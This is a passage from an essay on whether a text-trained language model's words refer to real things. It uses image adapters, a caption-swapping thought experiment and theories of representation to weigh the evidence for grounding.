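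Evidence about the neocortex comes at a coarser scale. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) used artificial networks to predict activity in people's language cortex as they read captions. Vision-model embeddings of the pictures described did only slightly worse than language-model embeddings of the captions. Much of what the language cortex represents about a caption must therefore also be recoverable from a picture. But the predictions depend on a map fitted between the embeddings and brain activity, so they don't show that people use the same neural code for sentences and scenes.

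### Are the model's words about the world?

A model trained only on text has never encountered a bridge, so some philosophers conclude that its word "bridge" is not grounded, meaning that nothing connects the word to actual bridges. A text-learned latent that responds to photographs of bridges does not by itself prove that the connection was there all along.

The adapter makes it hard to infer a shared concept from a shared response. Suppose someone trains an adapter for a frozen language model on captions in which "bridge" and "airport" are swapped. The model would probably call a photographed bridge an airport, and its airport latent might well be active on the photograph, even though nothing inside the language model had changed. So whether the bridge latent responds to bridges under the usual adapter depends partly on the captions, which people wrote while looking at the pictures.

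The exchange might be hard to learn, however. Texts about bridges mention rivers and texts about airports mention runways, and photographs have similar patterns. A linear adapter would have to work against those patterns, and the extra training it needed would measure how well the structure learned from text already fits the visual world. A cleaner test would be to train the adapter without any pictures or captions of bridges and then show it a picture of one. If the bridge latent were active, the adapter could not have learned this from pictures paired with the word, although the image encoder might still have learned about bridges from captions.

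Whether such a fit amounts to grounding depends on the theory of representation. Yetman, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, distinguishes two ways for a state to carry information. It can correlate with something because of a causal connection, as smoke does with fire, or it can correspond to it in structure, as a map does to a city. Text could give a model this structural correspondence before any adapter exists. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation consists in carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. On that view, a text-trained model could already represent bridges, and its response to photographs would be further evidence that it does, but the representation would not depend on that response.

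Others hold that carrying information is not enough and that a word refers to bridges only if its use depends in the right way on bridges themselves. With an image encoder and an adapter added, the whole system does depend on bridges in this way, or at least on photographs of them. The language model alone depends on them less directly, through people who saw bridges and wrote about them. Many people know the Golden Gate Bridge only from what others have written or told them, and we don't usually doubt that they are talking about it. But they have seen other bridges, or at least rivers and roads, and the dispute is about whether a system can refer to bridges without any such experience.
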